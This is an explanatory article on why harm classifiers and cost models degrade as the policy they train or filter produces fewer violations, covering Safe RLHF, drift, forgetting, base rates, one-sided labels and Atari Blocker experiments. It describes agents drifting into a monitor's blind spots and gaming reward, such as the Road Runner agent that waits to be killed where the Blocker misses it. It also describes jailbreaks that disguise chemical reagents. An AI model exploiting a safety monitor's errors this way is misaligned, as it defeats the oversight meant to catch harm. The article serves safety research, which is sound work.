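# Keeping harm classifiers accurate as the policy they police stops producing violations

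## What is a harm classifier, and how does it shape the policy it judges?

A harm classifier is a model that scores text, images or actions for whether they break a set of rules about harm. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers also use them during training to penalise a system for harmful behaviour. The classifier is usually a neural network, and it needs examples of harm to train on. Many of those examples come from the failures of the system it judges, so as that system becomes safer, it produces fewer of them.

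The word "policy" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards, the policy is the trained system itself. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a probability distribution over the actions available in a given situation, which for a chatbot means the possible answers to a prompt. Moderation teams use the same word for a rulebook. *SafetyPairs* (2025), a paper on training image classifiers, uses this second sense when it refers to image safety "under the given policy". Here, "policy" always means the trained system, and "content rules" means the rulebook.

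Content rules can be broad or narrow. Dai and colleagues used 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and counted an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written much narrower rules for some of its classifiers, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An example that breaks the content rules is a violation, regardless of how the classifier labels it.

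### As a filter on a deployed service

The more familiar use of a harm classifier is to filter exchanges between a finished policy and its users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Because the first classifier can only escalate, it can have a low threshold for suspicion. In one version of the system, it passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on numbers the policy has already computed while writing its answer, so screening adds almost no computation. On production traffic, this system flagged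 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

The classifier judges the answer together with the prompt because a disguised answer can look innocent on its own. For example, attackers had persuaded the policy to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

A flagged query is not always refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes.

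A filter does not change the policy. If it misses a violation, one bad answer gets out, which may be serious if the answer concerns a weapon, but the miss does not make the policy more likely to produce another.

### As a penalty during training

When a harm classifier is used to train a policy, its errors spread to the policy. A classifier whose score is used as a penalty or constraint on the policy is called a cost model, and Safe RLHF provides a clear worked example.

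The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training pushes the policy towards answers with a high predicted reward. Dai and colleagues point out that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also much more harmful. So they had workers rank answers on the two qualities separately, and trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. A positive cost means the answer is harmful, and a negative cost means it is harmless.

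In words, the aim is to make the answers as helpful as possible on condition that none of them is harmful. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues relaxed the condition to one about the average. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the policy's answer and $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable parameters. Then the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0,$$

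$$\text{where} \quad J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{and} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. The constant $d$ is a safety margin, which may be useful because the condition limits only the average. Suppose 99 answers each score −2 and one scores +10. The average is −1.88, which satisfies the condition at $d = 0$ even though one answer is plainly harmful. Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in their first round of training and to 3 in the next two, which required an average cost of −3 or lower.

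To solve a problem of this kind, they used a standard device, the Lagrange multiplier. It turns the condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[ -J_R(\theta) + \lambda \, J_C(\theta) \big].$$

Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the policy to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The other adjusts $\lambda$ itself:

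$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, J_C(\theta_k).$$

Here $k$ counts the updates and $\alpha$ sets their size. When the cost is above the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the multiplier rises. When the cost is below the limit, $J_C$ is negative and the multiplier falls, so training puts more weight on helpfulness. The first round started with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, so an excess cost of 2 would raise the multiplier only to about 1.02 in a single update, but training makes many updates.

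In a made-up example, the policy can give a full, harmful answer with reward 4 and cost 3, or a refusal with reward 1 and cost −4. With the multiplier $\lambda$ at 0.1, the harmful answer has the higher net reward, 3.7 to 1.4, and training makes it more likely. With $\lambda$ at 1, the refusal has the higher net reward, 5 to 1. But if the cost model mistakenly gives the harmful answer a cost of −2, that answer has the higher net reward even with $\lambda$ at 1, 6 to 5, and training reinforces it.

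The multiplier doesn't protect against this mistake, because its only measure of harm is a moving average of the cost model's own scores. If the cost model underrates violations, the average understates harm and the penalty weakens for every answer, including the ones the cost model scores correctly. If the cost model instead scores harmless answers as harmful, it pushes the policy towards refusing them, which is known as over-refusal.

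### How the cost model learns where zero is

All of this depends on zero being in the right place. Dai and colleagues secured it by collecting two kinds of judgement. For each answer, workers marked whether it was safe. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they also marked which was the more harmful. The cost model's loss, the quantity that its training makes as small as possible, has one term for each kind:

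$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big)\big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l,x)\big)\big].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In each pair, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer (the subscript stands for "win", although the winner here is the worse answer), and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one.

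The first term, the ranking loss, depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, and it shrinks as the more harmful answer's score rises above the other's. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −1, about 0.13. So a cost model trained on this term alone could rank answers by harm without identifying which of them break the rules.

The second term sets the boundary at zero by shrinking when harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below. Suppose the first answer in the pair is harmful and the second harmless. With scores of 5 and 3, this term is about 3.06, nearly all of it because the harmless answer scores above zero. With scores of 1 and −1, it is about 0.63. Dai and colleagues interpret the term as a further ranking, in which each answer is compared with an imaginary one that scores exactly zero.

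They also tested the method without each part. When they used a plain safe/unsafe classifier's output as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved much less. Without the classification ability, the cost has no meaningful zero to guide changes to the multiplier, so the method reduces to a fixed penalty weight. They tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed helpfulness or harmlessness, and the intermediate ones still did worse than the changing multiplier. This evidence comes from one small model, Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, but the reason for wanting both parts doesn't depend on the model.

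Without harmful answers in the data, the first term can only rank harmless answers against one another, and the second has no examples to constrain the boundary from above.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Four numbers describe how well a classifier is doing, and they can move independently. Violations are the positive class, in the sense in which a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Take an invented batch of 10,000 exchanges:

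| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all examples that are violations: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Recall** is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged examples that are violations: 80 of 179, or about 45%.
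- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless examples that the classifier wrongly flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, which is a property of the traffic. If prevalence dropped to 0.1% while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would catch 8 of the 10 violations in every 10,000 exchanges and wrongly flag about 100 harmless exchanges, for a precision of around 7%.

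The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic is the share of all exchanges flagged, rightly or wrongly, and is not one of the four. If violations are rare, the false-positive rate can be at most slightly above 0.05%. Recall can't be calculated from the flags alone, because it also requires a count of the violations the classifier missed.

### The loop

In Safe RLHF, the answers that workers label come from the policy in training, in its latest version. That closes a circle:

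1. The policy answers a set of prompts, and some of its answers are violations.
2. Workers label the answers, and the cost model trains on the labels.
3. Training with the cost model's penalty makes the policy less likely to give answers that score as harmful.
4. The safer policy answers the next set of prompts and commits fewer violations.
5. Workers label those answers, and the cost model's new training data contains fewer fresh examples of harm.

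A team that has the budget to label 10,000 answers a round collects 5,000 violations from a policy that fails half the time, but only ten from a policy that fails once in a thousand answers. Dai and colleagues ran into this shortage within three rounds. As training went on, their policy learned to handle most of their safety-related prompts, so from the second round they used red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make the policy fail, to find prompts it still handled badly.

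The shortage of violations also affects systems other than chatbots. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) covers policies that learn from a fixed dataset of past behaviour containing few violations, and its method generates extra unsafe samples to compensate. In a test with 10% unsafe data, a rival method that used no generated unsafe samples was more sensitive to which unsafe examples were in the dataset, though its average performance barely changed.

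How much a policy's improvement affects its classifier depends on where the classifier's training data comes from. A classifier trained on the policy's own violations gets fewer new examples as the policy improves. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their filters on synthetic exchanges generated from the content rules, a supply that doesn't shrink when the policy improves.

Weak classifiers can delay a product's release, whatever the cause of the weakness. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable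 models require".

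## Why would fewer violations make the classifier worse?

A shortage of new violations does not damage a classifier by itself. Its weights don't change between training runs, so a classifier that could recognise a certain bomb recipe in March will still recognise it in June. When accuracy does fall as a policy gets safer, there are at least four possible causes, which are easily confused. The policy's answers may drift away from the examples the classifier learned from. The classifier may forget old harms when a team retrains it on new data. A smaller share of its flags may be correct simply because violations are rarer. Reviewers may label only the items it flags or only those it passes. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, retraining on recent answers helps against drift but can make the classifier forget old harms.

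### Drift towards the classifier's mistakes

Drift is a change in the examples a classifier is given, compared with those it was trained on. Training a policy causes drift because it deliberately changes the policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains how this drift affects a reward model, and the argument also applies to a cost model.

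Suppose the reward model learns from answers by an initial policy $\pi^1$, which training then turns into a policy $\pi^i$. Write $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\phi)$ for its average loss on answers from a policy $\pi$. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the parameters that fit the initial policy's answers best, and $\phi^*$ the ones that fit the current policy's answers best. Then

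$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\phi^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\phi^*).$$

This inequality holds by the definition of $\phi^*$, and its two sides are typically equal only at the first step of training. Labelling more answers from $\pi^1$ doesn't close the gap, because even an unlimited supply of them leads to $\phi^\circ$.

The gap depends on the reward model being an imperfect approximation of human judgement. If the model could represent that judgement exactly, and had learned it, the same parameters would be best for every policy, and the policy's answers could change without making the model less accurate. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift when the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) also points out that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not already the best possible one.

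Ackermann and colleagues showed the effect on a toy problem where a network with only four hidden units had to approximate a bumpy reward surface. The network was accurate near the initial policy's actions, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved away. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the initial policy's. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but it also discourages the large change that a harmful initial policy needs to become safe.

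Ackermann and colleagues instead retrained the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to the old labelled answers that the current policy was likely to produce. In a summarisation task judged by a larger reward model, the resulting policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% for standard training. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from retraining the reward model. In a separate comparison with one run each, standard training scored 59.6% and two rounds of the method scored 68.6%. A variant that kept the old reward model and changed only the policy from which the KL penalty was measured, using a more recent one, scored 67.5%.

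Drift is a bigger problem than it would be if the policy's answers changed at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, explains why. Training favours answers with a high predicted reward, and some answers have a high predicted reward only because the reward model overrates them. Optimisation therefore concentrates where the error is large and positive. Good accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule this out, because that data comes from the old distribution. With a cost model, the dangerous errors are negative ones, where harmful answers get a low predicted cost.

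In an invented example, a policy commits 100 equally common kinds of violation. The cost model catches all violations of 95 kinds and none of the other five, so its recall is 95%. Training then makes each of the 95 kinds a hundred times rarer and leaves the other five as common as before. For every 100 violations before training, there are now 5.95, and the cost model catches 0.95 of them. Its recall has fallen to 16%, although the model hasn't changed. True violations are down by 94% but flagged violations are down by 99%, so anyone who tracks only the flags will think the policy is safer than it is. Recall will fall further if the five missed kinds become more common, which they probably will if those answers earn a high reward for helpfulness.

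Drift does not need the classifier to be retrained. A classifier that stays fixed while the policy trains against it is fully exposed.

### Forgetting what the data no longer contains

Forgetting occurs when a network can no longer do something it had learned because later training data doesn't contain it. It requires retraining, since the weights otherwise stay fixed. A neural network uses the same weights for many different inputs, and each training update adjusts them to suit the current batch of examples. If the batch contains no violations of some kind, the training loss doesn't penalize an adjustment that ruins the scores for that kind.

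*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in game-playing agents called deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe by running into it. Once it succeeds, its new experience contains no examples of the catastrophe, so its estimates for those situations deteriorate and it returns to them. On a toy problem with two actions and a state described by a single number, the agents kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they went on learning. An agent that kept a table with a separate entry for every state wouldn't have this problem, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others.

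Keeping all the old data protects less than it seems to. An agent that samples evenly from its whole past keeps its catastrophes in the training data, but their share shrinks towards zero as it avoids new ones. A thousand catastrophes in the first 100,000 steps make up 1% of the data, but only about 0.01% after ten million more steps without one. Lipton and colleagues point out that large negative rewards for catastrophes didn't help either once those episodes had dropped out of the store of recent experience.

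The network that forgot in this work was the agent's own reward estimator, not a separate harm classifier. But moderation classifiers face the same risk. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025), a paper on hateful and other abusive content, describes how a model updated on data from a new domain can get worse at its earlier tasks.

It is less clear whether a classifier that performs worse has also lost the underlying knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes the two, and cites earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples undid some of the forgetting. If harm classifiers behave the same way, retraining on a small set of past violations might be enough to restore an old skill.

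### Precision falls with prevalence

The earlier batch of 10,000 exchanges already showed the third mechanism, a fall in precision that needs no change in the classifier. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The Dai and colleagues experiment supplies realistic values for $\pi$. On their evaluation prompts, workers judged 53.08% of the original policy's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the answers after three rounds of training. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate throughout. For every 10,000 answers, it would give these results:

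| Prevalence | Violations flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.08% | 5,043 of 5,308 | 47 of 4,692 | 99% |
| 2.45% | 233 of 245 | 98 of 9,755 | 70% |

After training, three in ten flags are wrong, up from almost none at the start. Restoring 99% precision at 2.45% prevalence would require a false-positive rate of about 0.024%, roughly a fortieth of the original rate. A team can lower the rate by raising the score at which the classifier flags an answer, but this reduces recall. The loss can be larger than average accuracy suggests. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), which tested detectors of unsafe and made-up content, notes that deployed detectors often need false-positive rates below 1%. Letting a model reason before classifying raised overall accuracy but reduced recall at those low rates.

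A recall of 95% is also optimistic for many real classifiers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses occurred because its content rules cover only four types of harm. At those recall rates, still with a 1% false-positive rate and 2.45% prevalence, the formula gives a precision of about 62% for Llama Guard 3 and 56% for ShieldGemma.

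People tend to overlook the effect of rarity when they judge a detector, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical behaviour by language models, guards against this by calculating precision at a prevalence of 8%. Qwen3-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-27B both had precision below 50% at that prevalence, so most of what they flagged would be harmless. The 8% is the rate of malicious user queries, used as a stand-in for the rate of unethical behaviour by models.

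### Correcting the scores for a new base rate

Many classifiers give a probability as well as a yes or no. A calibrated score of 0.90 means that 90% of the examples with that score are violations. But this is true only at the prevalence for which the classifier was calibrated. If prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, Bayes' rule turns the old score $p$ into a new one $p'$ by shifting its log-odds:

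$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If a classifier is trained on half violations and half harmless examples, the last term is zero. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.20. At a prevalence of 2.45%, the odds of a violation before looking at the answer are 0.0251 to 1, whose logarithm is −3.68. The sum is −1.49, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.18, so an answer scored at 0.90 is probably harmless. For a violation to be more likely than not, the original score has to exceed about 0.976.

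The correction needs no retraining, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes for medical tests, where disease prevalence often differs between study patients and clinic patients. The correction may make little difference if the classes are well separated, because most scores are then already close to 0 or 1. It also does not fix a score that was wrong to begin with. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the shift.

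The formula assumes that only the proportion of violations has changed, not what they look like. Training against a cost model breaks this assumption. In the example with 100 kinds of violation, the high-scoring ones nearly vanished while the low-scoring ones stayed as common as before. The correction would lower every answer's score by the same amount in log-odds, so it would understate the risk of the low-scoring violations, which haven't become rarer and which the classifier was already missing.

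Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found a mixed case when they used a language model to judge whether a policy's answers to maths problems were correct. They calibrated the judge on a mix of easy and hard problems. When they trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, although just 17% of the answers were right. The changed base rate can't be the whole explanation, because the chance that the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one was 0.956 in the main experiment but 0.89 on the hard problems. A change in base rate alone would not have affected that number. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That could fix the average score but not the ranking, because this kind of recalibration keeps the answers in the same order.

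### One-sided labels

When a classifier determines which outputs people review, it also determines which outputs get labeled. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this problem using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges do not release defendants at random. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data comes from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

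*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with this problem. In moderation, the problem can take two opposite forms, depending on where the labels come from. If reviewers see only flagged items, they can correct false alarms but never find the violations that the classifier missed. At 2.45% prevalence, the reviewers in the table above would read 331 answers, and the 12 missed violations would be among the 9,669 they don't read. Retraining on the reviewers' labels can then teach the classifier to stop flagging some items, but the labels include none of the violations it missed.

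If the labels come from what happens after release, such as users' complaints, they reveal some of the harmful answers the classifier missed but none of the harmless ones it blocked. A classifier that is too cautious can therefore stay that way.

The standard statistical remedy for a biased sample is to give more weight to under-represented kinds of item. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail when earlier decisions determined which items were labelled, even if those decisions used no information missing from the data. One reason is that when a fixed threshold determines which items are reviewed, those below it are never labelled, so there are no examples to give more weight to.

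*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how far retraining can go wrong. In moderation terms, every item is a violation, with 10% of one kind ($x = 1$) and 90% of another ($x = -1$). The classifier gives each item a probability $\sigma(\phi x)$ of being a violation, where $\sigma$ is the function from the cost model's loss and the weight $\phi$ can be anything from 0 to a maximum $B$. Reviewers see only the items with $\phi x \ge 0$.

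If reviewers labeled everything, the best available weight would be 0, which gives both kinds a probability of one half. But under any positive weight, reviewers see only the rarer kind. All of those are violations, so a larger weight always fits the labels better, and retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, $B$. If $B$ is 5, the retrained classifier gives the more common kind of violation a probability of 0.7%.

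The example is contrived, since no classifier of this form could give both kinds a high probability. It proves that the error can be as large as the range of parameters allows, but not that it usually is. Still, the items never change in the example, so the missing labels alone cause the damage. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious estimate for the unlabelled items, based on upper and lower limits for the probability that each is positive. They prove that this keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the right answer, and the bound tightens as more items have labels.

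One-sided labels can make a classifier worse only if someone retrains it on them. A frozen classifier keeps whatever accuracy it had.

### The general theory: predictors that change their own data

A harm classifier used in training is one of a class of predictors that change the data they are later applied to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of these predictors. Its simplest example is a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A harm classifier has the opposite effect, because once it scores some kind of answer as harmful, training makes that kind of answer rare.

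The theory describes the feedback with a map $\mathcal{D}$, which takes a predictor's parameters $\phi$ to the distribution of data that appears when that predictor is in use. The performative risk is the predictor's average loss $\ell$ on the data that it brings about itself:

$$\text{PR}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

Teams rarely minimise this directly. They retrain on the latest data, which amounts to

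$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

If the process settles, it reaches a performatively stable point, where retraining returns the same predictor. This isn't necessarily the performatively optimal point, where the risk is lowest.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable point and an optimum with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\phi X$. The predictor estimates that probability as $\tfrac12 + \phi X$, so $\varepsilon$ measures how much the prediction changes the coin's probability of heads. Each retraining replaces $\phi$ with $\mu + \varepsilon\phi$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $\phi$ starts at zero, its successive values are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching a stable point at 0.25. The average squared error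 is 0.188 there, but it is lowest at 0.33, where it is 0.183. At that optimum the predictor exaggerates the coin's bias, but it also strengthens that bias, which makes the coin easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two ways of doing well "learning" and "steering" in *Performative Prediction*, a later review with the same main title. A cost model is meant to steer. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that changing the world through predictions trades off against learning from it, which is close to a formal statement of the cost model's problem.

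Retraining settles in the coin example because the coin responds only mildly to the prediction. In general, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If one of the proof's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

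Harm classifiers don't fit these assumptions well. The loss of a neural network generally lacks the required curvature, and the data can change sharply when the classifier changes. Suppose a good classifier leads to a policy with no violations. On that policy's answers, a classifier that passes everything makes no mistakes, so retraining on those answers alone can produce one. Training the policy against that classifier can then bring back violations, which provide the data to train a good classifier again. This cycle has no stable point, and it closely resembles what Lipton and colleagues saw in their agents.

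The basic theory probably exaggerates the speed of such a cycle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this theory the world has no memory, so the response to each predictor is the same as if it were the first one deployed. But a policy carries its weights from one round to the next, and may go on refusing harmful requests for some time after the penalty has stopped working. The paper also covers a version of the theory with memory, which seems the better model for this case.

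Their survey relates this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that data can shift without anyone gaming the measure. A navigation app that sends every driver down the fastest road makes that road slow, though no driver meant to mislead it. Similarly, a harm classifier's precision falls and labels become one-sided even if nothing pushes the policy towards the classifier's errors.

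### When the loop is harmless

Freezing the classifier removes much of the problem, because a frozen classifier can't forget what it learned or be skewed by one-sided labels. Drift can still make it less accurate, so whether freezing is safe depends on the harm and on the policy.

If the harm is simple enough for the classifier to have learned the true rule, drift does little damage. For example, the test for whether a robot arm has crossed a marked line is the same wherever the arm is. The paper on medical biomarkers gives the example of a fitted curve that still worked when the new data sampled the inputs differently, because it had captured the true relation. Content rules for language are seldom that simple. One item in *Safety-Flag* is a sentence proposing to keep disabled children out of public schools. It contains no slur, and OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose language model used as a moderator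 in the test, let it through.

Drift does the most damage when something pushes the outputs towards the classifier's errors. Filtering the outputs of a finished policy creates no such pressure, although people who write jailbreaks may supply it. Training a policy against a cost model does create it, but the policy doesn't always find errors to exploit. In the main experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, a policy trained for 100 steps to earn high scores from a frozen judge. Across 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. A maths answer is either right or wrong, the judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and the run was short. The base rate also changed little, with accuracy on a standard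 test rising from 72.2% to 76.8%, whereas violations in the Safe RLHF experiment fell by a factor of more than 20.

Precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the classifier is frozen, the harm is simple and there is no pressure towards errors. But if the remaining violations look like the earlier ones, the log-odds correction is valid, and a team can apply it without training anything.

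## What happened in experiments where the policy kept getting safer?

Experiments provide good evidence that a policy can drift into a classifier's blind spots, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of violations makes a retrained classifier worse. The best-documented series of retrained cost models lost accuracy, but several other things changed between rounds.

### A frozen classifier in three Atari games

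Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked in *Trial without Error* whether a game-playing agent could learn without ever making a catastrophic mistake. A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours of play. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action, so the Blocker both filtered its actions and determined its penalties. The Blocker's weights stayed fixed while the agent kept learning.

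The researchers chose one kind of catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. The researchers then attached the Pong Blocker to other agents, including one with a different learning algorithm and one that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped all of their catastrophes too, and the agents still mastered the game.

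The Blocker still missed nothing after the agent learned to avoid the zone, even though catastrophic actions had fallen from about one frame in 166 to about one in 100,000. This counts against the idea that a safer policy must end up with a worse classifier. But the conditions were easy. The harm depended on little more than the paddle's position, and a very small network could learn it from 120 examples, which came from an agent that was still failing often.

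Even after mastering Pong, the agent itself sometimes forgot to avoid catastrophic actions. It attempted one about once in 100 episodes, and the Blocker had to stop it. Attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode when learning was switched off, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing its actions at random. These attempts resemble the relapses that Lipton and colleagues saw in their agents, and suggest that a policy that keeps learning may keep producing a few violations indefinitely.

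The results were worse in Road Runner, a game in which the player collects points while running from a coyote. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, which earned the agent more points than the second level did, so the reward favoured a violation.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had started running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there until the coyote killed it. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because that position looked different from its training examples.

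Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on the 20,000 frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate dropped from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still 100 deaths per million frames. An agent with no oversight had a rate of 0.005.

The Road Runner failure is a clear case of a policy drifting towards a classifier's mistakes. Forgetting can't explain it, because the Blocker's weights hadn't changed. It is also poor evidence that a shortage of violations caused the failure. The repair used the old frames with better labels, which should have helped much less if the main problem had been a lack of examples from late in training.

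### What labelling costs once violations are rare

One remedy the researchers suggest for drift is to bring the human overseer back when the agent's behaviour has changed. But by then the agent seldom attempts a catastrophe, so the overseer has to watch many more frames to see an attempt. The researchers derived a simple formula for how much work this takes.

The total labelling time $C$ is the time per label, $t_{\text{human}}$, multiplied by the number of frames to label. Suppose the classifier needs $N_{\text{cat}}$ examples of catastrophes, and one frame in every $\rho$ shows a catastrophe. The person then has to label $\rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$ frames, so

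$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, and there were 166 frames per catastrophe ($\rho$), so labeling came to 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes and $\rho$ had risen to around 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, it would take about two weeks.

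The 110-day figure for labelling Pong is an estimate of how long the team would have needed if it had started with an agent that was already well behaved. The team avoided this by labelling early, when violations were still common.

The same arithmetic applies to language models, because $\rho$ is one divided by prevalence. In the Safe RLHF experiment, prevalence fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, so finding 120 violations would take about 226 labels at the start and about 4,900 at the end, roughly 22 times as many.

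The formula assumes that someone labels everything in the order it arrives, but a team can reduce $\rho$ by making the agent seek out catastrophes or by calling on the overseer only when the agent nears danger. The formula also treats $N_{\text{cat}}$ as fixed, although a classifier needs more examples to learn a more varied kind of harm. Saunders and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms could increase the amount of labelling needed, because an agent that learns quickly soon stops failing.

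Violations can also be scarce because the agent hasn't yet reached the situations where they happen. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all of them, which would take a person at least a year to oversee.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

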